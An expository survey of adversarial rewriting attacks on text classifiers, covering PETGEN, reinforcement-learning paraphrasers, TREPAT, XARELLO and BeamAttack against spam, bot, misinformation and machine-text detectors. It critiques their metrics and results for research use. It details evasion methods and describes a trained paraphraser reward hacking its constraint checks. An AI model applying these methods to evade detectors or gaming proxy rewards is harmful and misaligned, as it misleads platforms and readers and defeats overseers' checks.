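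The attack's success rate also depends on how many recent posts the generator learns to match. Against TIES on Yelp, it was 23.6% with one recent post, 35.8% with three and 27.3% with five. He and colleagues chose three after comparing these results, so PETGEN's lead over Malcom may partly reflect the tuning. With one recent post, the lead against TIES would shrink from 14 points to less than two, and against HRNN on Yelp PETGEN would fall slightly behind Malcom, 17.3% to 18.0%.

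### Do the posts sound like the user?

He and colleagues measured relevance as similarity to the target context, to the user's recent posts and to earlier posts on related subjects. On Yelp, PETGEN scored highest on all three. All three scores compare LDA topics, and the score for related subjects also reuses the similarities $a_t$ that weight the history inside the generator. As with Malcom's topic scores, the attack has an advantage because it uses the measure itself.

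A high score for similarity to recent posts doesn't necessarily mean the writing is natural. In the tests with TIES on Yelp, PETGEN's posts scored 0.397, while the real reviews that CopyCat reposted scored 0.271. People change the subject, so a post that stays unusually close to the last three could look odd.

None of the scores measures personal style. BLEU compares the generated posts with the test data, so text that resembles other people's reviews can score well. To test style directly, researchers could train a model to recognise authors and check whether it attributes each generated post to the right user. They could also show readers a user's history and ask them to tell the real next post from the generated one.

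In PETGEN's human evaluation, two people compared 50 pairs of posts, one generated by PETGEN and one by Malcom, and chose the more realistic. They called 40% of the pairs equally realistic and preferred PETGEN in 58.33% of the remaining judgements. If the percentages cover both people's answers, that is 35 out of 60. If those 60 judgements were independent, random guessing would favour PETGEN at least that often about 12% of the time. Because both people judged the same pairs, the judgements were not independent, and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The study included no human-written posts, so it cannot show whether PETGEN's posts would pass as real.

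A fake review also has to serve its purpose, which is usually to praise or criticise a restaurant. A sentiment program gave 70.8% of PETGEN's Yelp posts the same sentiment as the user's real post. This may be little better than chance, because random pairs would agree 68% of the time if four in five of both the generated and the real posts were positive.

### Evidence beyond the words

In *ROBAD*, the same researchers (He, Ahamad and Kumar, 2025) built a defence. They trained a new classifier on ordinary histories and on the same histories with an imitated attack post at the end, and they trained it to represent both versions similarly. On Yelp, its F1 score was 0.708 without an attack and 0.700 under PETGEN's attack.

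In the same experiments, PETGEN did much less damage than in 2021, even to the undefended TIES. It lowered the F1 score on Yelp from 0.683 to 0.661, compared with a drop from 0.686 to 0.501 in 2021. The *ROBAD* paper does not explain the difference. A post by LLaMA, a general-purpose language model, lowered the score to 0.659, so an attacker might gain little from training a specialised generator.

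Platforms can also use evidence that is unaffected by a new post. Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner (2020) describe in *TIES* how Facebook's full system takes as input a sequence of actions, such as liking, messaging and friending, and information about the accounts involved. They combined it with a classifier that uses over 1,000 other features and was more accurate than TIES alone. PETGEN's results are therefore weak evidence of how easily one post could fool Facebook.

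The Wikipedia data come from *VEWS* (2015), in which Kumar, Spezzano and Subrahmanian identified vandals with over 85% accuracy without using the text of the edits. They relied on behaviour such as how quickly users edited and which pages they chose. For example, 65% of benign users made their first edit on a discussion page or another non-article page, compared with 10% of vandals. A vandal could copy that habit, but not by changing the wording of the next edit. For Yelp, *Opinion Spam Detection* (2022) reports that adding a network of connections between users improved spammer detection by at least 10%.

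An account's age is even harder to fake. Katyal (2026), in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, compared classifiers on 2,432 Twitter accounts by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random bot a higher score than a random human. The AUC was 0.977 for a classifier using features such as account age and follower counts, and 0.830 for one using features of the text. On a separate test set, simulated rewriting of the bots' posts lowered the text classifier's AUC from 0.842 to 0.785 but left the other classifier's essentially unchanged, because rewriting a post does not change features such as account age. The accounts may have been unusually easy to tell apart, because 46% of the humans had Twitter's verified badge and almost none of the bots did.

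But attackers can change some of this other evidence. In *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024), Feng, Wan and colleagues had language models repeatedly rewrite a bot's posts, using the confidence scores that a separate classifier gave to earlier versions. The models also suggested which accounts the bot should follow or unfollow. These changes together lowered the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%. Feng and colleagues left follower counts and creation dates alone because a language model cannot easily help to change them. An attacker can instead buy an old account, although Katyal notes that this costs money and leaves its own traces.

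## Paraphrasers trained by reinforcement learning

Malcom and PETGEN learn from gradients, so they need the parameters of the target classifier or a surrogate, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a score for each finished text. Roth and colleagues (2024) used it to train a rewriting attack from the classifier's confidence alone. They started with a paraphraser built on T5, a language model that turns one text into another, so training only had to push it towards rewordings that the classifier gets wrong.

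### From a score to a gradient

Let $\pi(x' \mid x)$ be the probability that the paraphraser rewrites the original $x$ as $x'$, and let $r$ be the reward for that rewrite. The expected reward for one original is a sum over every sentence the model could write:

$$J = \sum_{x'} \pi(x' \mid x)\, r(x, x')$$

The reward for a given sentence is a fixed number, and only the probabilities depend on the model's parameters. Since the gradient of $\log \pi$ is the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$,

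$$\nabla J = \sum_{x'} r\, \nabla \pi(x' \mid x) = \sum_{x'} \pi(x' \mid x)\, r\, \nabla \log \pi(x' \mid x)$$

Nobody can add up all possible sentences, but the last expression is an average over the model's own output, so a sample can estimate it. The model writes one paraphrase, receives its reward and minimises

$$L = -r \log \pi(x' \mid x)$$

This is the REINFORCE algorithm from 1992. It does not need Gumbel-softmax because no gradient passes through the classifier or the choice of words.

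Single samples give very noisy estimates. Roth and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline $b(x)$, the average reward for the model's recent paraphrases of the same original. If that average is 4, a paraphrase with a reward of 10 counts as +6 and becomes more probable, while one with a reward of zero counts as −4 and becomes less probable. Without the baseline, a reward of zero would make the loss zero, and the model would learn nothing from that paraphrase. This still happens with originals whose paraphrases have never received a reward, because their baseline is also zero.

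A model that pursues reward alone may forget how to write. The full loss therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the original paraphraser $\pi_0$:

$$L = -\left[\, r - b(x) - \beta D \,\right] \log \pi(x' \mid x), \qquad D = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log \pi(x' \mid x) - \log \pi_0(x' \mid x)\right]$$

The average of $D$ over many paraphrases is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Dividing by the number of tokens $T$ stops the penalty from growing with length. The log-probability outside the brackets is also averaged per token.

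With $\beta = 0.4$, the penalty is mild. If the trained model gives each token of a paraphrase three times the probability that the original model gave it, $D$ is 1.10 and the penalty is 0.44. To cancel the maximum reward of 10, each token would have to be about 70 billion times as probable as under the original model. The penalty therefore matters mainly when a paraphrase earns about as much as the baseline.

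### The reward and its constraints

The reward depends on how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. If $f(x)_y$ is its confidence in the correct label $y$, then

$$r = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(10,\ 35\, \delta\, [f(x)_y - f(x')_y]\right)\right)$$

where $\delta$ is 1 if the paraphrase meets every constraint and 0 if it fails any of them. Suppose confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.40. The raw reward is 0.55, scaling turns it into 19.25, and the cap cuts it to 10. If the paraphrase fails a constraint, it earns nothing.

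The reward is a rough guide to success because it reaches its cap of 10 once confidence in the correct label has fallen by 0.29, even if the classifier's answer doesn't change. With two labels, a paraphrase that lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.66 earns the full 10 although the classifier still gets the answer right, while one that lowers it from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the answer and earns only 3.5.

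There are five constraints:

| Requirement | A paraphrase fails if |
|---|---|
| No contradiction | an inference model gives at least a 0.2 probability that it contradicts the original |
| Similar meaning | the cosine similarity of the two sentence embeddings is below 0.8 |
| Acceptable English | an acceptability model gives it a probability below 0.5 |
| Similar length | it is more than 30 characters longer or shorter than the original |
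| No added contrast phrase | it starts or ends with a phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless" that the original lacks there |

The last two came from trial and error. The model had raised its reward, whatever the correct label was, by writing very short sentences or by softening a sentence with a contrast phrase at the start or end, so the team banned both.

### Fewer queries for each text

Roth and colleagues tested the system on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, with two labels, and on financial news from Financial PhraseBank, with three. All the texts had at most 32 tokens. The paraphraser wrote 48 candidates for each test sentence, and the attack succeeded if at least one changed the label and met the constraints. The baseline attacks had to meet the same constraints. They replace words one at a time, and the strongest can also add and delete words.

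| Attack | Rotten Tomatoes, success | Queries per text | Financial PhraseBank, success | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser before training | 14.5% | 48 | 11.3% | 48 |
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 | 50.9% | 72 |
| BAE-R | 65.2% | 53 | 60.4% | 76 |
| IGA | 86.9% | 512 | 76.1% | 860 |
| Strongest word-editing search | 93.9% | 976 | 91.2% | 1,331 |
| Paraphraser after training | 85.5% | 48 | 88.1% | 48 |

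The trained paraphraser beats attacks that use a similar number of queries by a wide margin. Only the strongest search beats it on both datasets, and that search uses at least 20 times as many queries. On the film-review dataset, an average of 19.6 of the 48 candidates succeeded, so an attacker who stopped at the first success would often need only a few queries.

The paper gives its best results as 85.5% and 88.1% in the results table and the comparison with other attacks, but as 61.9% and 82.0% in one sentence of the text. The table reports the best of three training runs, chosen on validation data, and the runs varied a lot. The lower figures may be averages over the runs, which would better indicate what an attacker could expect from a single run.

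The query counts also leave out training. In each pass through the Rotten Tomatoes data, the model writes one paraphrase of each of 2,972 training reviews, then 48 more of each to update the baseline, and 48 of each of 367 validation reviews. That makes up to 163,000 queries per pass, and training could run for 100 passes. The trained model uses 928 fewer queries per review than the strongest search, so the attacker has to attack about 176 reviews to offset the queries used in one pass.

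Training therefore suits someone who plans to attack the same classifier many times, or who can train against a surrogate. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) similarly notes that training XARELLO, another attack that uses reinforcement learning, can greatly reduce the queries needed for later texts, but may not be possible if the platform updates its classifier often.

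Besides sentiment, the method also worked on classifying questions by the kind of answer they ask for. It succeeded on 95.8% of questions against a BERT classifier, compared with 42.2% before training and 91.2% for the strongest search. One listed success changes "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?". The new question asks for directions more than a location, so the original label may no longer be correct. The classifier chose "abbreviation", which is wrong for either question.

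### How many rewrites kept the correct label?

The constraints are meant to preserve the correct label. To check this, Roth and colleagues had three annotators compare adversarial texts with 41 originals from Financial PhraseBank. The annotators judged that the trained paraphraser had kept the correct label 59% of the time, the strongest search 50% of the time, and the untrained paraphraser every time.

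Multiplying success rates by these percentages gives a rough estimate of how often each attack produces a real error. The estimate is about 52% for the trained paraphraser (88.1% times 59%) and about 46% for the strongest search (91.2% times 50%), so the paraphraser is slightly ahead despite its slightly lower success rate.

That lead is not reliable. The annotators judged texts from a different run, which used a more varied decoding method and had a success rate of about 80%. Multiplying that rate by 59% gives 47%, almost the same as the rival's figure. With only 41 originals, the gap between 59% and 50% could also easily be due to chance. The annotators were co-authors of the paper, although they did not know which method had produced each text.

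The estimate could also be too low. The paraphraser often produces many successful candidates for one original, and the attack needs only one that keeps the true label. If an attacker picked the best candidate by hand, the share of real errors would rise.

The untrained paraphraser always kept the true label but succeeded on only 11.3% of originals, so its rate of real errors was about 11%. Training still raised that rate to about 50%, a four- to fivefold increase, while the raw success rate rose almost eightfold.

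### What the paraphraser learned to exploit

Texts from all three methods in the human study had to pass the same five checks. Among the texts that passed, the correct label had changed in 41% of those from the trained paraphraser and in none of those from the untrained one. The comparison is uneven because the untrained model's texts came from only 18 originals, which were presumably the easiest to attack. But a difference this large suggests that the checks became much less reliable once a model was trained to pass them.

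Each check stands in for a human judgement that is impractical to collect during training. A similarity threshold of 0.8 may separate good paraphrases from bad ones in ordinary text, but reinforcement learning pushes the paraphraser toward exceptions, because a sentence that passes the check and misleads the classifier gets the full reward even if a reader would reject it. Researchers call this reward hacking.

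Roth and colleagues list changes the model made during training to a review of a film that is "ambitious and well-intentioned" but "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". It cut the sentence off before the criticism. It deleted "fails to", which turned the criticism into praise. It also added "and" six times at the end, inserted phone numbers, translated some words into French and added a rhetorical question. Some, but not all, of these texts violated the constraints.

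Fixes like the length rule are only partial. The rule blocks cutting off the criticism, which removes 43 characters. But six extra "and"s add only 24 characters and two phone numbers add 26, so the acceptability model has to catch those. The truncated sales figure described earlier, "from EUR 59.", lost just ten characters and passed every check.

The ban on contrast phrases had a similar gap. For one negative film review, all eight candidates shown from the most successful decoding method end with "but there is something" or a fragment of it. This ending hints at a redeeming quality, much as "nonetheless" would, but it is not on the list of banned phrases.

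A deeper problem with the contradiction check is that a rewrite can reverse the sentiment of the original without contradicting it. One financial sentence reports that a company will cut up to ten jobs. In all eight displayed rewrites from the same decoding method, the company is successful or has success in cutting them. Both versions can be true together, so an inference model is unlikely to flag a contradiction, but the added word makes bad news sound good. A check for label preservation would have to test the label itself. The obvious tool is another sentiment classifier, but it might share the target's weaknesses.

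These stock phrases appear across many inputs, and Roth and colleagues compare them to universal triggers. The researchers would prefer rewrites tailored to each sentence. A defender could block a repeated phrase, as with universal triggers, but the experiments did not include an input filter.

*A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2022), the short forerunner to this work, says that the reward avoided many cases of reward hacking. The longer paper is more cautious, describing the constraints as proxies for human preferences that remain useful as long as the exploits stay limited. It suggests using actual human preferences in future.

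### Rewarding mutual implication

Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, built a similar system, Targeted Paraphrasing via RL (TPRL), to make classifiers more robust. It starts from FLAN-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They first trained it on 96,073 pairs of paraphrases, filtered from 560,550. The filters removed pairs that differed too much in meaning and pairs that shared too many words, so the model learned to make substantial changes.

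The reward is a weighted sum, without hard constraints:

$$r = 0.5\,\left[1 - f(x')_y\right] + 0.5\, MI(x, x')$$

$MI$, or mutual implication, averages an inference model's probability that the original implies the rewrite and its probability that the rewrite implies the original. Kassem and Saad prefer it to embedding-based measures such as BERTScore, which rates "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as very similar. Neither sentence implies the other, so their mutual implication should be low.

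A weighted sum lets a rewrite make up for lost meaning by lowering the classifier's confidence further. Suppose one rewrite lowers confidence in the correct label to 0.40 and has a mutual implication score of 0.90. Its reward is 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75. Another lowers confidence to 0.02 but has a mutual implication score of only 0.50, perhaps because it drops half the information. Its reward is almost the same, at 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74.

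Averaging the two directions causes a related problem. "The acting is superb but the plot is dull" implies "the acting is superb", but the reverse does not hold. If the two probabilities are 1 and 0, mutual implication is 0.5, even though the paraphrase has lost the criticism. Kassem and Saad later filter the finished texts, but they remove only those below 0.5, so this paraphrase would pass. Using the lower probability instead of the average would reject it.

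TPRL learns through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the model can change in one update. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right)\right]$$

where $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, and $A$ is the advantage, meaning how much better the result was than expected. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, raising a token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain in that update. One lucky paraphrase therefore cannot change the model drastically.

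PPO limits how much each step can change the model, but many small steps can still add up to a large change. Kassem and Saad therefore also use a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.2. Their version of PPO considers only the most probable tokens at each point, which makes the search over a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens easier. Even so, the generator never learned an effective attack for one combination of classifier and dataset.

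### What TPRL changed

Kassem and Saad tested five classifiers on film-review sentiment, news topics, hate speech and offensive language. They report accuracy on the adversarial texts instead of the usual attack success rate. The classifiers averaged about 70% accuracy on paraphrases from the model before reinforcement learning and 38% on paraphrases from TPRL. An older attack that rewrites text in styles such as Shakespeare's or the Bible's reduced average accuracy further, to 31%.

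People judged 72% of TPRL's rewrites of film reviews valid, compared with 32% for the style attack and 52% for a method that imposes a new sentence structure. The TPRL figure comes from only 36 texts, so the true share could plausibly be from 56% to 84%. The paper describes the test as a comparison of sentiment, but under the printed instructions, judges decided whether two sentences had the same meaning and could accept partial equivalence. A rewrite that lost the review's main criticism might pass, so the 72% is not directly comparable with the 59% for financial news.

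The automatic scores again depend on which measure was used in training. TPRL's texts averaged about 90% on mutual implication, which was part of the reward. They scored lowest of the four methods on cosine similarity, which was not part of the reward, for four of the five classifiers. Kassem and Saad argue that cosine similarity undervalues paraphrases with very different wording. This is plausible, especially since they trained the model to vary its wording, but the same pattern would appear if the model were exploiting mistakes by the inference model that scores mutual implication.

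They then added the rewrites to the training data under the original labels and retrained each classifier. Accuracy on ordinary test data rose in 19 of 23 cases, and the average gain across all 23 was about half a percentage point. Retraining on the style attack's texts usually reduced accuracy on ordinary test data. Retraining on the rewrites raised accuracy on TPRL's own texts only from 38% to 45%.

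As with CAT-Gen, part of that remaining error may come from rewrites whose correct label has changed. Retraining on those rewrites would also train the classifier on some wrong labels.

The small gain on ordinary text may come from training on varied paraphrases in general, and have little to do with each classifier's weaknesses. DeBERTa's accuracy on two-label film reviews rose from 94.89% to 95.82% after training on rewrites designed to fool it, but reached 96.15% with rewrites designed to fool a large BERT model.

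### Balancing two goals in newer systems

Kassem and Saad name the single combined reward as a limitation, since the system has two goals. Researchers returned to this problem in 2026 with paraphrasers meant to evade detectors of machine-written text. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) used a weighted sum in which evading the detectors counted ten times as much as similarity to the original.

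In *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) adjust the weight on similarity during training, raising it when the average similarity of the rewrites falls below a chosen threshold and lowering it when the average is above the threshold. This avoids the all-or-nothing reward of Roth and colleagues.

Against the detector used in training, a model trained without a similarity requirement succeeded 89.5% of the time. With a BERTScore threshold of 0.85, success fell to 72.5%. A fixed weight on similarity was hard to set. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 cut success from 76.8% to 34.7% but raised average similarity only from 0.834 to 0.837, still below the threshold. The adjustable weight controls only the average, so individual rewrites can fall well below it. BERTScore also has the weakness that the iPad example illustrates.

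All these 2026 paraphrasers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), which applies it to sentences meant to be hard to translate, explains why it suits rewriting: many different rewrites may be acceptable, and the method needs only to know which are better than others. The model writes several rewrites of one original, and each gets an advantage of

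$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

If four rewrites earn 8, 2, 2 and 0, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 3, so their advantages are 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. The group's mean replaces the baseline $b(x)$ and is never out of date, because it is computed from the current model's output.

Reinforcement learning does not guarantee fluent text. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to swap individual tokens, using the raw fall in the classifier's confidence as the reward. On three tests of natural language inference, the attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy to between 0.8% and 2.0%, with an average of 13 to 16 queries per text. It had no constraint on grammar, and in one example it replaced a full stop with the letter "g", producing "peopleg".

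Training also contributed much less here, because the same search with an untrained model already cut accuracy to between 2.1% and 5.7%. Arbitrary swaps misled the classifier so easily that the model had little left to learn. Chen and colleagues tried three versions of the reward and found none consistently better.

### When the classifier gives only a label

All these attacks need a confidence score, but many real systems return only a label. A rewrite that lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.55 then gets no reward, the same as one that has no effect. In the question-sorting test, even against an ordinary BERT classifier, the untrained paraphraser produced on average 1.9 successes among 48 candidates, so about 24 of every 25 early attempts would get no reward. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) rejects reinforcement learning for attacks on misinformation detectors largely because, with so few rewards, the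 model would have to find successful rewrites by chance before it could learn from them. Its method, like that of Bethany and colleagues, has large language models revise the text over several attempts, without any training.

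## TREPAT: rewriting misinformation with few queries

Training Roth and colleagues' paraphraser can take 163,000 queries for a single pass through the data. A platform would probably block an account that submitted even a small fraction of that. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024, revised 2025), Przybyła, McGill and Saggion allow the attacker about 50 queries per text. Platforms do not disclose how many posts they accept from one user, but the researchers cite estimates of 10 to 100 a day.

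TREPAT needs no training. A general-purpose language model generates new wordings for a text, and a search then finds which parts of those wordings change the classifier's label.

TREPAT works within a realistic query limit, but it needs the classifier's probability, such as "27% credible", whereas a user normally learns only whether the platform rejected a post. The team kept this requirement so that platforms could test their own classifiers with TREPAT but outsiders could not use it directly against them.

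### From one rephrasing to several small changes

TREPAT first splits the text at line breaks and the ends of sentences. It also splits long sentences at commas, dashes and similar marks if each piece has at least 60 characters. It splits the text because small language models tended to leave things out when they rephrased longer passages, and it sets a minimum length because shorter pieces gave them too little context.

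The language model then writes several rephrasings of each piece. In the paper's example, the original is "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." One rephrasing is "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." An edit-distance algorithm finds the fewest word additions, deletions and replacements that turn one sentence into the other. TREPAT merges neighbouring edits, which leaves three changes:

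- "rise of" becomes "surge in"
- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
- "discontent" becomes "unease"

An attack that swaps single words could not make the second change, because it replaces three words with two.

Three changes can be combined in seven ways, but 20 can be combined in over a million. TREPAT therefore uses a beam search, which keeps the five versions that most reduce the probability of the original label. Suppose the classifier gives the food-price sentence a 0.80 probability of being misinformation, and the three changes individually lower this to 0.70, 0.62 and 0.77. TREPAT then tries pairs. If the first two changes together lower it to 0.48, the label changes after four queries, and "discontent" can stay. If TREPAT runs out of changes, the language model rephrases the best version so far and the search continues.

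TREPAT discards any change that only adds or only deletes words, because such a change is often half of moving a word from one place to another. When "Yesterday prices rose" becomes "Prices rose yesterday", the algorithm records a deletion at the start and an addition at the end, and making only the deletion would lose the date.

Larger language models were not reliably better. The team tried six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the smallest did best on both kinds of long text. Of the instructions they tried, the ones that worked best were to make news and encyclopaedia text less formal and Twitter threads more formal. This suggests that the classifiers rely partly on the usual style of each source.

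### The BODEGA score

The team scored TREPAT with BODEGA, a benchmark that Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) introduced in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*. For an original text $x$ and a rewrite $x'$, the score is

$$B(x, x') = C(x, x') \times S(x, x') \times K(x, x')$$

$C$ is 1 if the classifier's label changes and 0 if it does not. $S$ is semantic similarity according to BLEURT, a model trained to judge how close two sentences are in meaning. For longer texts, BODEGA pairs up the sentences and averages their scores. $K$ is character similarity,

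$$K(x, x') = 1 - \frac{d(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other, and $|x|$ is the length of $x$ in characters. All three parts lie between 0 and 1, and an attack's overall score is the average over all texts, with zero for each failure.

TREPAT, for example, changed 44.4% of the labels from a BERT fact-checking classifier. The successful rewrites had an average semantic similarity of 0.82 and character similarity of 0.92. Multiplying the three figures gives a score of about 0.33, and the share of labels changed would have capped the score at 0.444 even if the rewrites had been perfect. An attack that changes two thirds of the labels with a similarity of 0.7 on both measures would also score about 0.33, so the three figures are more informative than their product.

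The share of changed labels differs from the usual attack success rate because, in these tests, it covers every text, including those the classifier originally mislabeled. An attack therefore counts as successful even when it accidentally corrects the classifier's mistake.

### Results with fifty queries

BODEGA has four tasks, each with about 400 texts for testing attacks. The tasks are recognising propaganda techniques in single sentences, deciding whether Wikipedia evidence refutes a claim, detecting Twitter threads that start from a rumour, and identifying news articles from strongly partisan sources. The target classifiers were a small recurrent network, BERT, and the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma language model, all trained for these tasks.

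The table shows the results against BERT. Each cell gives the share of labels changed, followed by the BODEGA score. "Whole rephrasings" is a simpler version of TREPAT that uses the language model's rewrites without breaking them up. BeamAttack, like BERT-Attack, replaces words with suggestions from a language model.

| Task (average length) | BERT-Attack | BeamAttack | Whole rephrasings | Full TREPAT |
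|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda (24 words) | 34.6%, 0.231 | 24.0%, 0.171 | 56.3%, 0.156 | 38.7%, 0.231 |
| Fact-checking (41 words) | 30.9%, 0.229 | 10.1%, 0.088 | 64.4%, 0.378 | 44.4%, 0.335 |
| Rumours (320 words) | 5.3%, 0.027 | 3.6%, 0.031 | 17.1%, 0.099 | 14.2%, 0.118 |
| Partisan news (709 words) | 0%, 0 | 0%, 0 | 30.0%, 0.265 | 18.5%, 0.172 |

One of the two TREPAT versions had the best score, or tied for it, in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and classifier. TREPAT's advantage is largest on long texts, where the older attacks waste their queries. BERT-Attack first hides each word in turn to see which ones affect the classifier's output, so on a 709-word article it reaches the query limit before replacing any words.

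This weakness is easy to reduce. When the team had BERT-Attack choose words at random instead, it changed 11.0% of the news labels against BERT and 27.8% against the smaller Gemma model, where full TREPAT changed only 15.0%. The team did not adapt BeamAttack in a similar way, and acknowledges that other methods could probably do better if tuned for few queries.

The team also tried limits of 10, 100 and 250 queries. Averaged over all tasks and classifiers, both versions of TREPAT clearly beat the older attacks at limits from 10 to 100. BeamAttack showed an advantage only at 250 queries.

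The fact-checking and rumour results assume the attacker has unusual control over the input. BODEGA lets the attacker alter the Wikipedia evidence as well as the claim in fact-checking, and other people's replies as well as the first post in rumour detection. Przybyła and colleagues defend this by pointing out that anyone can edit Wikipedia or reply from an anonymous account, but posting a new reply is different from rewording someone else's.

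### When whole rephrasings do worse

TREPAT breaks up rephrasings because whole ones were usually not directly useful in early tests. They contain many changes, while a good adversarial text may need only one. The final results on propaganda support this. Against the larger Gemma model, whole rephrasings flipped 74.8% of the labels and recombined changes flipped only 39.2%. But whole rephrasings had the lower BODEGA score (0.156 versus 0.238), with an average semantic similarity of 0.41 and character similarity of 0.36.

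The input here is a single sentence, so a complete rephrasing can replace most of the text, whereas rephrasing one sentence of a news article leaves the rest unchanged. Against BERT, whole rephrasings of news had a semantic similarity of 0.90 and a character similarity of 0.98, and they changed more labels than recombined changes did. They also scored higher for every classifier on both news and fact-checking, and in nine of the 16 combinations overall.

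Much of the disadvantage of whole rephrasings elsewhere comes from the character score. "They don't have a clue" means nearly the same as "they know nothing at all", but the two phrases share few characters. If the score left out character similarity, whole rephrasings would rank first in 13 of the 16 combinations. They still lose more meaning than recombined changes according to BLEURT, so splitting them up does help, but less than the BODEGA scores indicate.

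Rewriting a whole text can lose its meaning. In the first BODEGA experiments, SCPN, an earlier paraphraser, changed 82% of the labels on news articles with about 12 queries per text. But the semantic similarity was 0.09, so the rewrites had almost nothing in common with the originals, and the BODEGA score rounded to zero.

### What the linguists preferred

Two linguists compared rewrites from TREPAT and the strongest older attack for each task and classifier, using a sample of 350 cases in which both attacks had succeeded. They saw the original and both rewrites, without being told which method had produced which, and chose the rewrite that better preserved the meaning and the one that sounded more natural. The table shows how often they chose TREPAT when they had a preference.

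| Task | Better meaning | More natural |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 63.6% | 52.5% |
| Fact-checking | 65.8% | 40.5% |
| Rumours | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Partisan news | 75.0% | 59.4% |

TREPAT preserved meaning better in every task. One original text says that Sleipnir, the horse of Norse myth, has eight legs. BERT-Attack changed the number to six, while TREPAT produced "eight hooves!", which is odd but keeps the number. In another text, BERT-Attack replaced the name of the *Guardian* newspaper with "forward".

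The linguists preferred TREPAT for naturalness only about half the time overall. TREPAT combines changes from different rephrasings, which can repeat information, as in a claim that a film is "an american 1986 american movie". BERT-Attack's version of that claim changed the year to 1987, which reads well but is wrong.

Judging naturalness was also difficult. When both linguists had a preference about the same case, they agreed 63% of the time on naturalness and 75% on meaning, where guessing would give 50%. Their preferences show only which rewrite was better, so a rewrite that lost half the original's meaning could still be preferred to one that lost all of it.

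### Learning from earlier attacks

TREPAT starts afresh with every text, but an organised group spreading misinformation could learn from each attempt. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) imitate such a group in *Know Thine Enemy* with XARELLO, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to learn which word replacements work against a particular classifier.

XARELLO considers 20 replacements for every word or part of a word in a text. A neural network estimates the value of each replacement, which is its total future reward. The reward is the fall in the probability of the original label, or 1 if the label changes. A replacement that does little by itself can therefore have a high value if it makes a later one more effective. During the attack, the network stays fixed and XARELLO tries the replacements with the highest estimated values.

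On fact-checking, XARELLO changed 99.5% of BERT's labels with an average of 7.4 queries per text. Without its learning phase, it changed 86.2% with 74 queries, and BERT-Attack changed 77.0% with 147. On news, XARELLO changed only 58.3% of the labels, while BERT-Attack changed 96.5%. Each attempt during learning allowed only five replacements, which rarely change the label of a whole article, so XARELLO had few successes to learn from.

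The 7.4 queries exclude the learning phase. XARELLO trained on up to 3,200 texts and went through the whole set 20 times, with as many as 25 queries per text each time, which allows up to 1.6 million queries. A single account limited to 50 queries a day would need almost 88 years to make that many. An attacker would have to control very many accounts or train XARELLO against a surrogate classifier.

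XARELLO's texts are also easier to filter. XARELLO often replaces parts of words, such as changing "hypocritically" to "hypoclipically". Readers may miss this because the beginning and end of the word look right, but a spell-checker would catch it. The TREPAT and XARELLO experiments did not include an input filter.

### BeamAttack without a query limit

In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who can make as many queries as needed. They extend an earlier attack that uses beam search to replace words, so that it can also delete a word or leave it unchanged. The attack collects several texts that change the classifier's label and returns the one with the highest BLEURT similarity to the original.

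BeamAttack changed at least 97% of the labels in 13 of 15 combinations of task and classifier. Both exceptions were on the rumours task, where it changed 80% of labels against BERT and 87% against RoBERTa, which had already been trained to resist adversarial texts. The average number of queries per text ranged from 499 to 15,458. On a sample of 30 propaganda sentences, widening the beam from 10 versions to 100 raised the BODEGA score only from 0.44 to 0.55, but increased the number of queries from 531 to 16,500.

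The language model that suggests replacements is not constrained to preserve the original word's meaning. For example, the claim that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" became "stopped being pants". The search also inserted "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488, much as a universal trigger uses the same words in many texts. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 7% of BeamAttack's texts kept their original meaning in the competition's human evaluation.

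### Does similarity to the original capture relevance?

For a rewriting attack, relevance means that the new text still serves the same purpose as the old one. BODEGA assumes that a sufficiently similar text has the same correct label, but this can fail. Changing "1986" to "1987" in the film claim alters one character out of about 48, so the claim alone has a character similarity of 0.98, but the true claim becomes false. The benchmark then counts the classifier's correct change of label as a successful attack.

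Przybyła and colleagues manually checked 80 texts that BERT-Attack generated to attack the recurrent network, taking the 20 with the highest BODEGA scores from each task. In 14 of them, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of the 14 were rumours and five were claims for fact-checking. Such changes are probably more common among all successful attacks, since the checked texts had the highest scores.

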